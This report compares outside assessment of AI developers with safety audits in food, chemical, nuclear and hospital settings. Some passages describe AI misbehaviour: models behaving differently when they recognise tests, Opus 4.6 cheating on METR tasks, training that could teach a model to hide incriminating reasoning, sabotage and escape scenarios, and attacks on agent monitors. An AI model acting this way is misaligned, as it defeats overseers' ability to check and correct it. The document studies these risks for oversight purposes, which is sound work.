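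In informal Slack polls, the company's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Test scores suggested that the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was close to 2 times, but it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

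Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7. METR reached a higher estimate because its access let it include data from models that Anthropic had not yet released. However, the test scores came from an index that Anthropic uses, and METR depended on the company for the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also warns that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations. Redactions hid from the public most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

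METR had been just as sceptical about staff opinion earlier in the year. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed the February risk report, concluded that a survey of how employees used a model provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the detail and framing of its questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. It judged that the risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

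For the August report, Anthropic gave METR a private version and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An assessor limited to published documents would have found it much harder to agree with Anthropic about the risk while disagreeing about the threshold.

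### OpenAI's November agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside assessors would get "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. They will receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each organisation's access depends on its task.

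| Assessor | Task | Access described so far |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), including failures that the company's own checks missed | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
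| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | Its researchers work inside OpenAI and report mainly to OpenAI's own staff |

OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. Goodfire's task looks more like a service to OpenAI than an assessment of it. Mowshowitz (2026) calls it close to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomes the choice of all four.

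OpenAI's terms are much narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can at least see the limits of the evidence. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

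Conversations with staff are the most contentious part. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

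Apollo also needs a second source for anything it hears. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo can publish that if it confirms the fact independently, for example from the monitoring logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Requiring a second source is good practice because the engineer may be wrong. But if Apollo cannot access the logs, OpenAI decides whether the engineer's account counts as evidence.

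Narrow access can be enough for a narrow question. METR will set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the training run it examines, and the transcripts of that run are better evidence about the model's behaviour than access to the company's offices would be. The disadvantage is that the company helped choose the question. An assessor who can read messages and talk to anyone may learn about a problem nobody had planned to look for, as the plant's assessor did when she saw the technician clean the valve.

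### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October, while it was still negotiating with assessors. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too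 much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns or to work closely with outsiders.

OpenAI gave a different account. It first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. In a longer statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that an internal investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. The company also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it agreed with the letter on the importance of monitoring models, and that it remained committed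 to outside assessors. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The November agreement shows that OpenAI did not cut METR off, but it doesn't establish why the three lost their jobs.

An engineer who has watched three colleagues leave after a dispute over contact with outsiders will probably tell assessors less in an interview, even if all three broke a reasonable rule. Clear written rules would help. Anthropic's staff may share anything with METR's team outside a few named categories, so an employee can work out what is safe to say. OpenAI's staff have to know whether they are on the list and what the agreed scope covers, so anyone unsure is safest saying nothing. In October, METR proposed that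 developers should allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters.

### Tests that a model recognises

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes from Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI. A good test result may then be as poor a guide to ordinary use as TÜV Rheinland's announced visits were to PIP's daily production. A bad result is still useful evidence, because the model misbehaved even though it may have recognised the test.

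Assessors therefore need evidence from ordinary use. One of Apollo's four questions is whether models have tried to undermine their developers' controls during everyday work by OpenAI's staff, and METR asked all four companies how they monitored their agents. Records of real use are also limited, because they contain few situations in which a model had both a reason and an opportunity to cause serious harm, and the company's monitors may have missed the ones that occurred. Raw chains of thought can help an assessor see whether a model recognized that it was being tested, although a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its answer.

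### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose graded AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, that differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts from the company without verifying it.

An AAL-1 audit covers a particular system within a limited time. The auditors rely heavily on information from the company, so their conclusion assumes that the company is broadly honest and has left out nothing important. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. Their near-term goal for the leading developers is AAL-2, where auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the organisation.

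Audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 would rely on fewer assumptions and cover the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, verification would be continuous, and auditors could rule out any deception big enough to matter, so they would no longer need to assume that the company is honest.

Suppose a developer says it ran its biological tests on the model it released. At AAL-1, the auditors might read the results and accept the developer's word about which version it tested. At AAL-2, they might compare the release records with the test logs and interview the people who ran the tests. At AAL-4, they would also need to be able to detect a developer that had forged the logs, told its staff what to say and given the auditors a different model to examine.

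METR's work with the four developers had some features of AAL-2, since it covered whole companies and drew on a good deal of non-public information. But it relied on what the developers said about their monitoring, and any of them could have withdrawn without explanation. Employee-like access at Anthropic should reduce that reliance, because METR's staff can compare what managers tell them with internal records and other employees' accounts.

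Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and want research and pilot projects to change that. For example, to rule out a hidden model, an auditor would have to account for all of the company's computing power, much as an inspector could have used PIP's invoices to account for its silicone. That would be hard because the company runs the software that records what its chips are doing, can rent more chips from other firms, and may use thousands of them for many jobs at once. The auditor would need records that the company can't alter, from every place where it computes, and enough people to read them all year, whereas even the best-placed assessor so far has only six people at one developer.

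## Grading findings, publishing them and having faults corrected

An assessor who has gathered enough evidence still has to turn it into findings that managers can act on and other people can check. A usable finding has four parts. At the plant with the 40 relief valves, one might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The plant's procedure requires technicians to test every relief valve at least once every 12 months |
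| Evidence | Two certificates for valve 23, dated 4 March 2025 and 6 May 2026; the planner confirmed that nobody tested it in between |
| Gap | Valve 23 went 14 months without a test |
| Cause | Engineers renumbered the vessel in January 2026, and the planning software dropped its valve from the list |

This finding forces the plant manager to deal with the list, and another auditor could look up the same certificates. If the auditor had written only that valve testing "needs improvement", the manager could have answered with a memo asking everyone to be more careful.

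Internal auditors usually name the cause of a fault. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for companies that sell certificates, forbids certification auditors from suggesting one. The audited company has to find the cause and the auditor judges its explanation, which keeps auditors from checking their own advice at the next visit.

### Major, minor and observation

Under the same standard, a gap is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't. Several minor gaps against one requirement can add up to a major one. The finding is probably minor if the software dropped only valve 23, but major if it dropped nine valves, because the plant has then lost control of its testing. An observation records a concern that breaks no requirement, such as only one employee knowing how to use the planning software.

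These grades measure damage to the management system rather than danger. If a technician left a shut-off valve closed beneath one relief valve, an auditor could grade the fault as minor because it was an isolated lapse, even though the vessel might soon burst. Under the ISM Code, the safety rules for shipping, a deviation is also major if it seriously threatens people, the ship or the environment and needs immediate correction. Audits of AI developers need this test too, because one filter left switched off can matter more than many late documents.

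### How a score of 96 can hide a fatal gap

Many audits add their findings up into a score. For example, an auditor might check 100 items at a melon packing house, each worth one point. A site with a torn fly screen, two unsigned cleaning records and no disinfectant in the wash water would score 96. If the disinfectant normally kills 99 per cent of the bacteria on the fruit, the melons now leave with 100 times as many, but the site loses only one point for it. A competitor with a working wash and 15 unsigned records would score 85 and look worse.

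Giving important items more weight solves this problem only if few items are important. With a pass mark of 85 per cent, the disinfectant would have to count 14 times as much as any other item for this site to fail (96 points out of 113). If ten of the 100 items counted 14 times each, the maximum would be 230 points. The site would lose 17 points and pass with 93 per cent, because its good marks on the other nine important items would offset the one failure that could kill someone.

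### "Superior" ratings before two fatal outbreaks

On 25 July 2011 an auditor scored the packing house of Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, at 96 per cent and rated it "superior". Six days later the first victim fell ill in a listeria outbreak that sickened 147 people and killed 33 of them.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee published its investigation in January 2012. The auditor had noted on the first page of his report that the farm added no antimicrobial to its wash water. Non-binding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised growers to take precautions of this kind, but the auditing firm didn't hold farms to it. When FDA investigators came in September 2011, they found water pooling on the floor and equipment that was hard to clean. Thirteen of the 39 swabs they took in the building tested positive for listeria. The auditor had recorded one of the most important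 faults, yet the farm lost no more than four points for everything he found.

The Peanut Corporation of America received the same rating in March 2008 for its plant in Blakely, Georgia. Salmonella in its products then made more than 700 people ill, and nine died. FDA inspectors who arrived in January 2009 found that the company's own tests had detected salmonella about twelve times in the previous two years, and that it had shipped products after a second test was negative. A better scoring rule would have helped only if the auditor had asked for those results and taken them seriously.

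Documents that a House subcommittee released in 2009 showed that the company had paid for the audit and knew when the auditor was coming. They also showed that Nestlé had sent its own auditors to Blakely in 2002 and decided not to buy there, partly because the plant didn't properly separate raw peanuts from roasted ones. The two visits were six years apart, so they don't prove that the later auditor overlooked the same faults. But Nestlé's auditors had a good reason to be strict, because the product would have carried Nestlé's name.

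### Four ways to reach an overall result

| Method | Result for the packing house with 96 passes and no disinfectant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Point total | 96 per cent, "superior" | Good marks offset a fatal failure |
| One critical failure fails the whole | Fail | Someone must have put the right items on the critical list |
| Maturity scale | Perhaps level 4 of 5 for records and level 1 for sanitation | Readers average the levels, and orderly processes can still produce dangerous fruit |
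| Narrative conclusion | "The site has no working control against contamination of the fruit" | Companies are hard to compare, and managers can haggle over the wording |

Some schemes combine grading methods. Under GLOBALG.A.P., a private standard for farms, a grower must meet every applicable "major must" and 95 per cent of the "minor musts". Under the Dutch rules for rating internal audit functions, failing one critical requirement can also lower the overall result.

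If a "critical" finding means the client loses its certificate, an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to write "major" instead, much as the auditors in Gujarat reported dust readings just below the legal limit. A second person who has never met the client should therefore confirm the grades, just as someone outside the audit team decides on a certificate.

A single score would be the worst choice for an AI developer, because excellent protection against model theft does nothing to stop a customer from using the model to design a pathogen. A narrative conclusion for each severe risk, with a short list of failures that rule out a favourable conclusion, would be more useful to a board. The list might include a safeguard that is switched off, or a dangerous-capability test that staff ran on the wrong version of a model.

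### From a finding to a correction that works

When technicians finally test valve 23, they correct the symptom but not the cause. The software will drop another valve the next time someone renumbers a vessel, so the plant has to repair the software and check every vessel that engineers have already renumbered.

Deadlines normally depend on the finding's grade. A dangerous fault needs an immediate stopgap, such as shutting down the vessel, even if the permanent repair takes months. Certification companies usually accept a plan for correcting minor findings and check the work at the next visit, but they have to verify that major findings have been corrected before they grant a certificate.

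Verifying that a fault has been corrected takes more evidence than people expect. Say that one safeguard change in 20 at an AI developer lacked the required approval, and the company has introduced a new form to prevent this. The assessor draws ten changes made since then and finds all ten approved. If the form had made no difference, she would still get this result about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10). As before, she needs 59 changes, all approved, to bring that chance down to 5 per cent.

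If a deadline passes, somebody above the responsible manager has to decide what happens next, so that managers can't extend their own deadlines. The board should see every overdue major finding, with its age and the reason for the delay. Calendar deadlines suit AI developers badly, because a 90-day deadline could expire after the next major release. Tying the deadline to the release would be safer, because the model would then stay inside the company until someone had verified the correction.

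### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower during a start-up. Liquid fuel shot out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 workers and injuring about 180. On the advice of the US Chemical Safety Board, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007.

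The Baker Panel found that BP had sometimes failed to deal promptly with the deficiencies that its audits, hazard studies, inspections and incident investigations identified, or to track them until they were resolved. Overdue inspections and tests of equipment were an especially clear example. Auditors also kept making the same findings, which suggested to the panel that BP was correcting symptoms rather than causes. The panel also criticised the audits for concentrating on whether the refineries had the management systems that the law required, and paying too little attention to how well those systems worked.

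According to the Chemical Safety Board's investigation, the workplace regulator, OSHA, cited a similar vent stack at the same refinery in 1992 as unsafe because it released flammable material into the air. Amoco, which owned the refinery at the time, contested the citation. OSHA dropped it in a settlement, and the company never connected the stack to a flare, which would have burned the material safely.

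BP also had trouble closing findings after the explosion. It promised a long list of corrections in a 2005 settlement with OSHA. Four years later OSHA issued 270 notices for hazards that it said BP had still not corrected. BP disputed them, then agreed in 2010 to pay $50.6 million, about $187,000 per notice.

### What makes companies act

A company that needs a certificate to trade, as shipping companies do, will usually correct any fault that would prevent it from getting one, but it has less reason to correct faults the assessor graded as minor. Customers can also get a company to correct faults if they look beyond the certificate, as Nestlé did. Kellogg, which bought peanut paste from the Peanut Corporation, relied on the supplier's "superior" rating.

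INPO, the American nuclear operators' institute, rates each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the ratings confidential, but the chief executives of the other operators learn them, as does Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own. The insurer has a strong interest in honest ratings, because its other members pay for an accident at a badly run plant. A poor rating can raise a plant's premium, which may persuade executives to improve training even if they doubt its value.

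Peer pressure was slow to work at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The political scientist Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, that the institute had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The following January INPO sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Rees concludes that the industry's self-regulation depends on a government regulator in the background that can close a plant.

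AI developers do not insure one another in this way, and an accident at one would not automatically cost its rivals money. A government could create a similar incentive by requiring developers to pay into a shared compensation fund and basing each developer's contribution on the assessor's findings.

### Confidential or public

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that plant staff will speak openly, without fear that their words will appear in a newspaper or in court. Confidentiality also makes it easier for reviewers to be blunt. In 1992 a federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument when it let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold from a public interest group INPO's reports on safety incidents, which INPO supplied voluntarily and did not normally release to the public.

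Because the ratings are secret, someone who lives near a nuclear plant can't find out whether INPO gave it a 1 or a 4. Nobody outside the industry can check whether the ratings are fair, or whether a plant has had the same finding three times. Secrecy works tolerably well when a powerful regulator has its own inspectors on site, as in American nuclear power. Frontier AI has no such regulator, so the case for publication is much stronger.

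One compromise between publishing a finding and keeping it secret is to give the company time to correct the fault in private. The American accounting board gives audit firms a year to deal with some of its criticisms this way, and security researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it in public. A time limit would suit most findings about AI safeguards, because an attacker could use the details until the company has repaired the fault. The existence of a major finding and its deadline could still be public from the start, and whether the company met the deadline could be published afterwards. What employees said in interviews should stay private.

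### What AI assessors may publish

No law yet settles these questions for frontier AI, so each assessor negotiates with the company. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In June, METR (2026) warned at the start of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. Anthropic had the power to veto METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) altogether.

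More recent agreements leave the assessors more room.

| Work | What the company may do | What the assessor may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, March 2026 | Redact sensitive information; veto publication | That the review was under way; whether Anthropic redacted anything |
| METR's embedded work at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Require narrowly defined redactions, with no veto | Its findings on risks, incidents and practices; its objections to a redaction, without revealing the content |
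| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion; decline to confirm what employees said | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them; that OpenAI declined to confirm something |

The redactions permitted for METR's embedded team cover much the same subjects as the limits on its access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. This protection is useful, but a company can usually give another reason. If it removes the evidence for a conclusion but leaves the conclusion in, readers have to trust the assessor.

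Under the terms of METR's November study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the study's conclusions depended on the redacted material, according to a German translation of METR's statement in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions extended to the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

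Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduced, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable for this subject, but a company could make it about almost any evidence of rapid progress. A second assessor with access to the full text could test the argument without publishing anything.

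METR has done something like this. For its sabotage review, it read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report. It asked how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company's interests outweighed the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements. Readers who can't see the redacted text learn a good deal from the answer to the last question. METR found the redactions broadly justified, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm.

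The veto is harder to justify, because the public never sees the reviews a company blocks, and the published ones may therefore be more favourable than the full set. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say throughout that a review was in progress, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR has said it wants future agreements to drop the veto, and the terms for its embedded team don't include one.

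### METR's review of the sabotage report

In its sabotage report, Anthropic argues that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, for example by planting hidden weaknesses in code or escaping the company's control. METR reviewed each claim in the argument, assessing whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It graded problems as minor, significant or critical, depending on how much they threatened the report's conclusion.

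METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and it found no critical issues. It had two main disagreements with Anthropic:

- The tests of the model's behaviour were weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed, because the model could probably recognise many of them as artificial. METR had also seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught. It counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it hadn't used identical methods to detect them.
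- Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do by itself. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 respondents believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally answered differently, including two who said it was already possible, and changed their minds only after the company followed up with them. The follow-up might have put pressure on them, which METR graded as a minor issue.

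The point became more serious when METR reviewed a second Anthropic report that used the same survey. Anthropic told METR that one of the five respondents had never directly answered the question, so the company had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also points out in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an answer from somebody who thought the chance was 40 per cent would have counted as evidence that the model was safe.

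METR found the evidence in the report inadequate but again agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating dangerous research. Without that outside evidence, it would probably have graded some issues as critical. METR's grades therefore measure whether the conclusion is right, given everything METR knows. A regulator judging a safety case would also want to know whether the company had proved its conclusion. METR found that it had not, but a reader who looked only for "critical" grades would miss this.

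### What Anthropic changed

METR sent Anthropic a first version of its sabotage review in February 2026, and Anthropic revised the report. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, but the two main disagreements remained. One of the significant issues it dropped was that Anthropic, in its central argument, had looked for bad goals arising mainly from reinforcement learning, although earlier stages of training could produce them too.

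The most valuable correction came from the first review in the series, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the models' written reasoning, which could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that this might not be true and revised parts of its report. If METR had accepted the first answer, it would have trusted the models' written reasoning too much.

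METR closed its finding on the miscounted survey answer in a weaker way. In May METR (2026) published two versions of its review. It treated the miscount as a significant issue in the original but left it out of the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. An auditor wouldn't normally close a finding just because it expected a correction. METR partly made up for this by keeping both versions public, recommending the original to readers and promising another review if the final changes affected its opinion.

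Most of these changes improved Anthropic's account of the risk without changing the risk itself. METR went further in its recommendations, advising Anthropic, for instance, to extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10 per cent of use to nearly all of it. The May review covered a different subject and didn't revisit that recommendation. In a plant's tracking system, the recommendation would have an owner and a deadline, and would stay open until someone had measured the coverage.

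Other work by METR has produced findings that a company could not resolve by revising a paragraph. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. METR plans a further assessment of OpenAI's monitors, which would be a good opportunity to repeat every attack that worked the first time.

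## Whether assessed organisations are safer

A company can correct every fault its assessor finds and still have as many accidents as before. To learn whether assessment reduces accidents, researchers need to compare assessed organisations with similar unassessed ones, and few have done so. The experiment in Gujarat measured pollution rather than accidents. The best accident studies are about government inspectors, who can fine a company and don't depend on it for their fees, so private auditors may well prevent fewer accidents.

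### Inspections chosen by lottery

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected. Relative to the comparison group, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall in injuries runs from about 2 per cent to more than 15 per cent.

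Random selection matters because inspectors usually go where something has already gone wrong. As Levine (2012) told a congressional committee, inspected workplaces therefore tend to have more injuries than others, which makes inspections look useless. But injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, with or without an inspection, so comparing the same workplace before and after an inspection makes inspections look more effective than they are.

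The researchers measured injuries by workers' compensation claims rather than by the logs that companies keep for the regulator. Inspectors often order a company to keep better logs, which can raise the number of recorded injuries even if the workplace is no more dangerous. According to Levine, the reported injury rates of very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after the federal regulator, OSHA, fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. The fall in claims in California seemed to last at least five years, and the researchers found no loss of jobs, sales or wages.

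Levine called the study a randomised controlled trial, but reviewers for the US Department of Labor did not accept this. The researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw, so they chose comparison firms by industry, region and size. Some of those firms may have been drawn and then skipped, because inspectors had some discretion. The reviewers rated the evidence "moderate", though they noted that the two groups had had similar injury records beforehand. The study covers only firms with a single site and at least ten employees.

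The same researchers later studied a federal lottery, and this time they knew which workplaces were in it. Each year OSHA listed workplaces with very high injury rates, and where a local office couldn't visit them all, software randomly chose which to inspect. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports the result for 13,251 workplaces in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Over four years, workplaces drawn for inspection had 3 per cent fewer injuries that kept someone off work than those not drawn. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 5 per cent that researchers usually allow.

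Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate a larger effect, of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9 per cent. One reason for the difference is that, by the end of the fourth year after the draw, inspectors had visited 78 per cent of the workplaces in the inspection group but also 28 per cent of the rest, so comparing the two groups shows only about half the effect of a visit. Employers reported these injuries to OSHA themselves, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that an inspection could lead an employer to record more injuries, by improving its logs, or fewer, in the hope of avoiding another visit.

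The two lotteries suggest that an inspection prevents between 3 and 10 per cent of injuries, which is worthwhile for a visit that cost OSHA about $3,400. But these were unannounced visits by officials who could start proceedings leading to a fine.

### Safer firms, or firms made safer

Certification is closer to private audit, but nobody assigns certificates at random. Levine describes how a worthless scheme could look effective. Suppose 100 plants with average injury rates adopt a safety method that does nothing. Two years later, by luck, 30 of them have far fewer injuries, and the scheme admits only those 30. Its operators can then truthfully report that members are safer than average and that their injuries fell after they adopted the method. Levine was criticising a federal programme for model workplaces, which requires a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in.

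Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, the standard on which ISO 45001 is based. They found evidence that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification and that workplaces became safer after certification. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022) reports that each additional injury or illness case was associated with a 21 per cent lower probability of adopting the standard in the next two years. For cases serious enough to keep someone off work, the figure was 36 per cent.

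BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* describes a study that paired each of about 300 certified workplaces with a similar uncertified one and compared how injuries changed in both. Injury and illness cases fell by 20 per cent more in the certified group.

That is twice the effect of a California inspection, which is surprising because a certification audit carries no fines. The company does have to build a whole management system before the audit, which may explain some of the difference. But pairing can only account for differences that appear in the data. A company that seeks a certificate may have just appointed a more demanding safety manager or replaced its old machines, and either could reduce injuries without the auditor's help.

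Less complete recording could also explain part of the fall in recorded injuries. David Michaels, a former head of OSHA, cited an official estimate that the main American injury survey captures only 40 to 70 per cent of injuries. If a workplace recorded 60 of every 100 injuries before certification and 48 afterwards, because managers now wanted a clean record, it would show a 20 per cent improvement even though nobody was safer. There is no evidence that this happened, but the study used injury data from the same federal statistics bureau. The certification companies' association supplied the certificate data. Bureau Veritas, which sells certificates, writes that the study "eliminates all doubt", but a study of this design cannot do that.

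Results from Spain are less encouraging. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, and certified firms had the higher rate. This doesn't show that certification causes deaths, because the figures are averages of individual firms' rates, and a single death in a firm of ten employees counts as 100 per 1,000 for that firm. After allowing for industry and size, the researchers found slightly fewer minor accidents in certified firms, but certification explained almost none of the variation. The survey covers one period and relies on interviews with managers,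 so it can't show what happened to a firm after it obtained its certificate.

The Spanish study also found selection in the opposite direction, with more certificates in industries that had more accidents, such as construction and metalworking. This is compatible with the American result, because a builder may need a certificate more than a bank does, while safer builders find it easier to get one. A comparison of certified firms with all others is therefore partly a comparison of more dangerous industries with safer ones.

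Earlier studies of the standard are mostly small, and Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues call this research inconclusive. One of the more relevant studies, *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014), found that safety improved at 211 certified American manufacturers. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, so that a fault in one step quickly affects the next. That would be good news for chemical plants, but these companies too had chosen to be certified. A certificate is probably a fair sign that a workplace is safer than others in its industry, but weaker evidence that the auditors made it safer.

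### Hospitals during and between visits

Most American hospitals are accredited, usually by the Joint Commission, whose surveyors arrive unannounced every 18 to 36 months and stay for about a week. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during those weeks with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. The study covered 1.7 million patients at 1,984 hospitals, according to Healthcare Dive. Within 30 days of admission, 7.03 per cent of patients from the survey weeks had died, compared with 7.21 per cent of patients from the surrounding weeks, or about one fewer death for every 560 patients. The difference was larger at major teaching hospitals, where the rates were 5.93 and 6.41 per cent.

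This design deals well with selection, because each hospital serves as its own comparison and doesn't choose the week. Hospitals also admitted about as many patients as usual, so they weren't simply turning people away. But nobody knows what staff did differently. The study found no significant change in its secondary outcomes, and the researchers said further work would have to identify the behaviour behind the fall in deaths, according to Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*.

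The result also raises doubts about accreditors' ratings. If care improves while surveyors are in the building and declines when they leave, they are assessing better care than patients normally receive. The comparison covers only seven weeks, so it can't show whether accreditation makes a hospital safer for the rest of the cycle.

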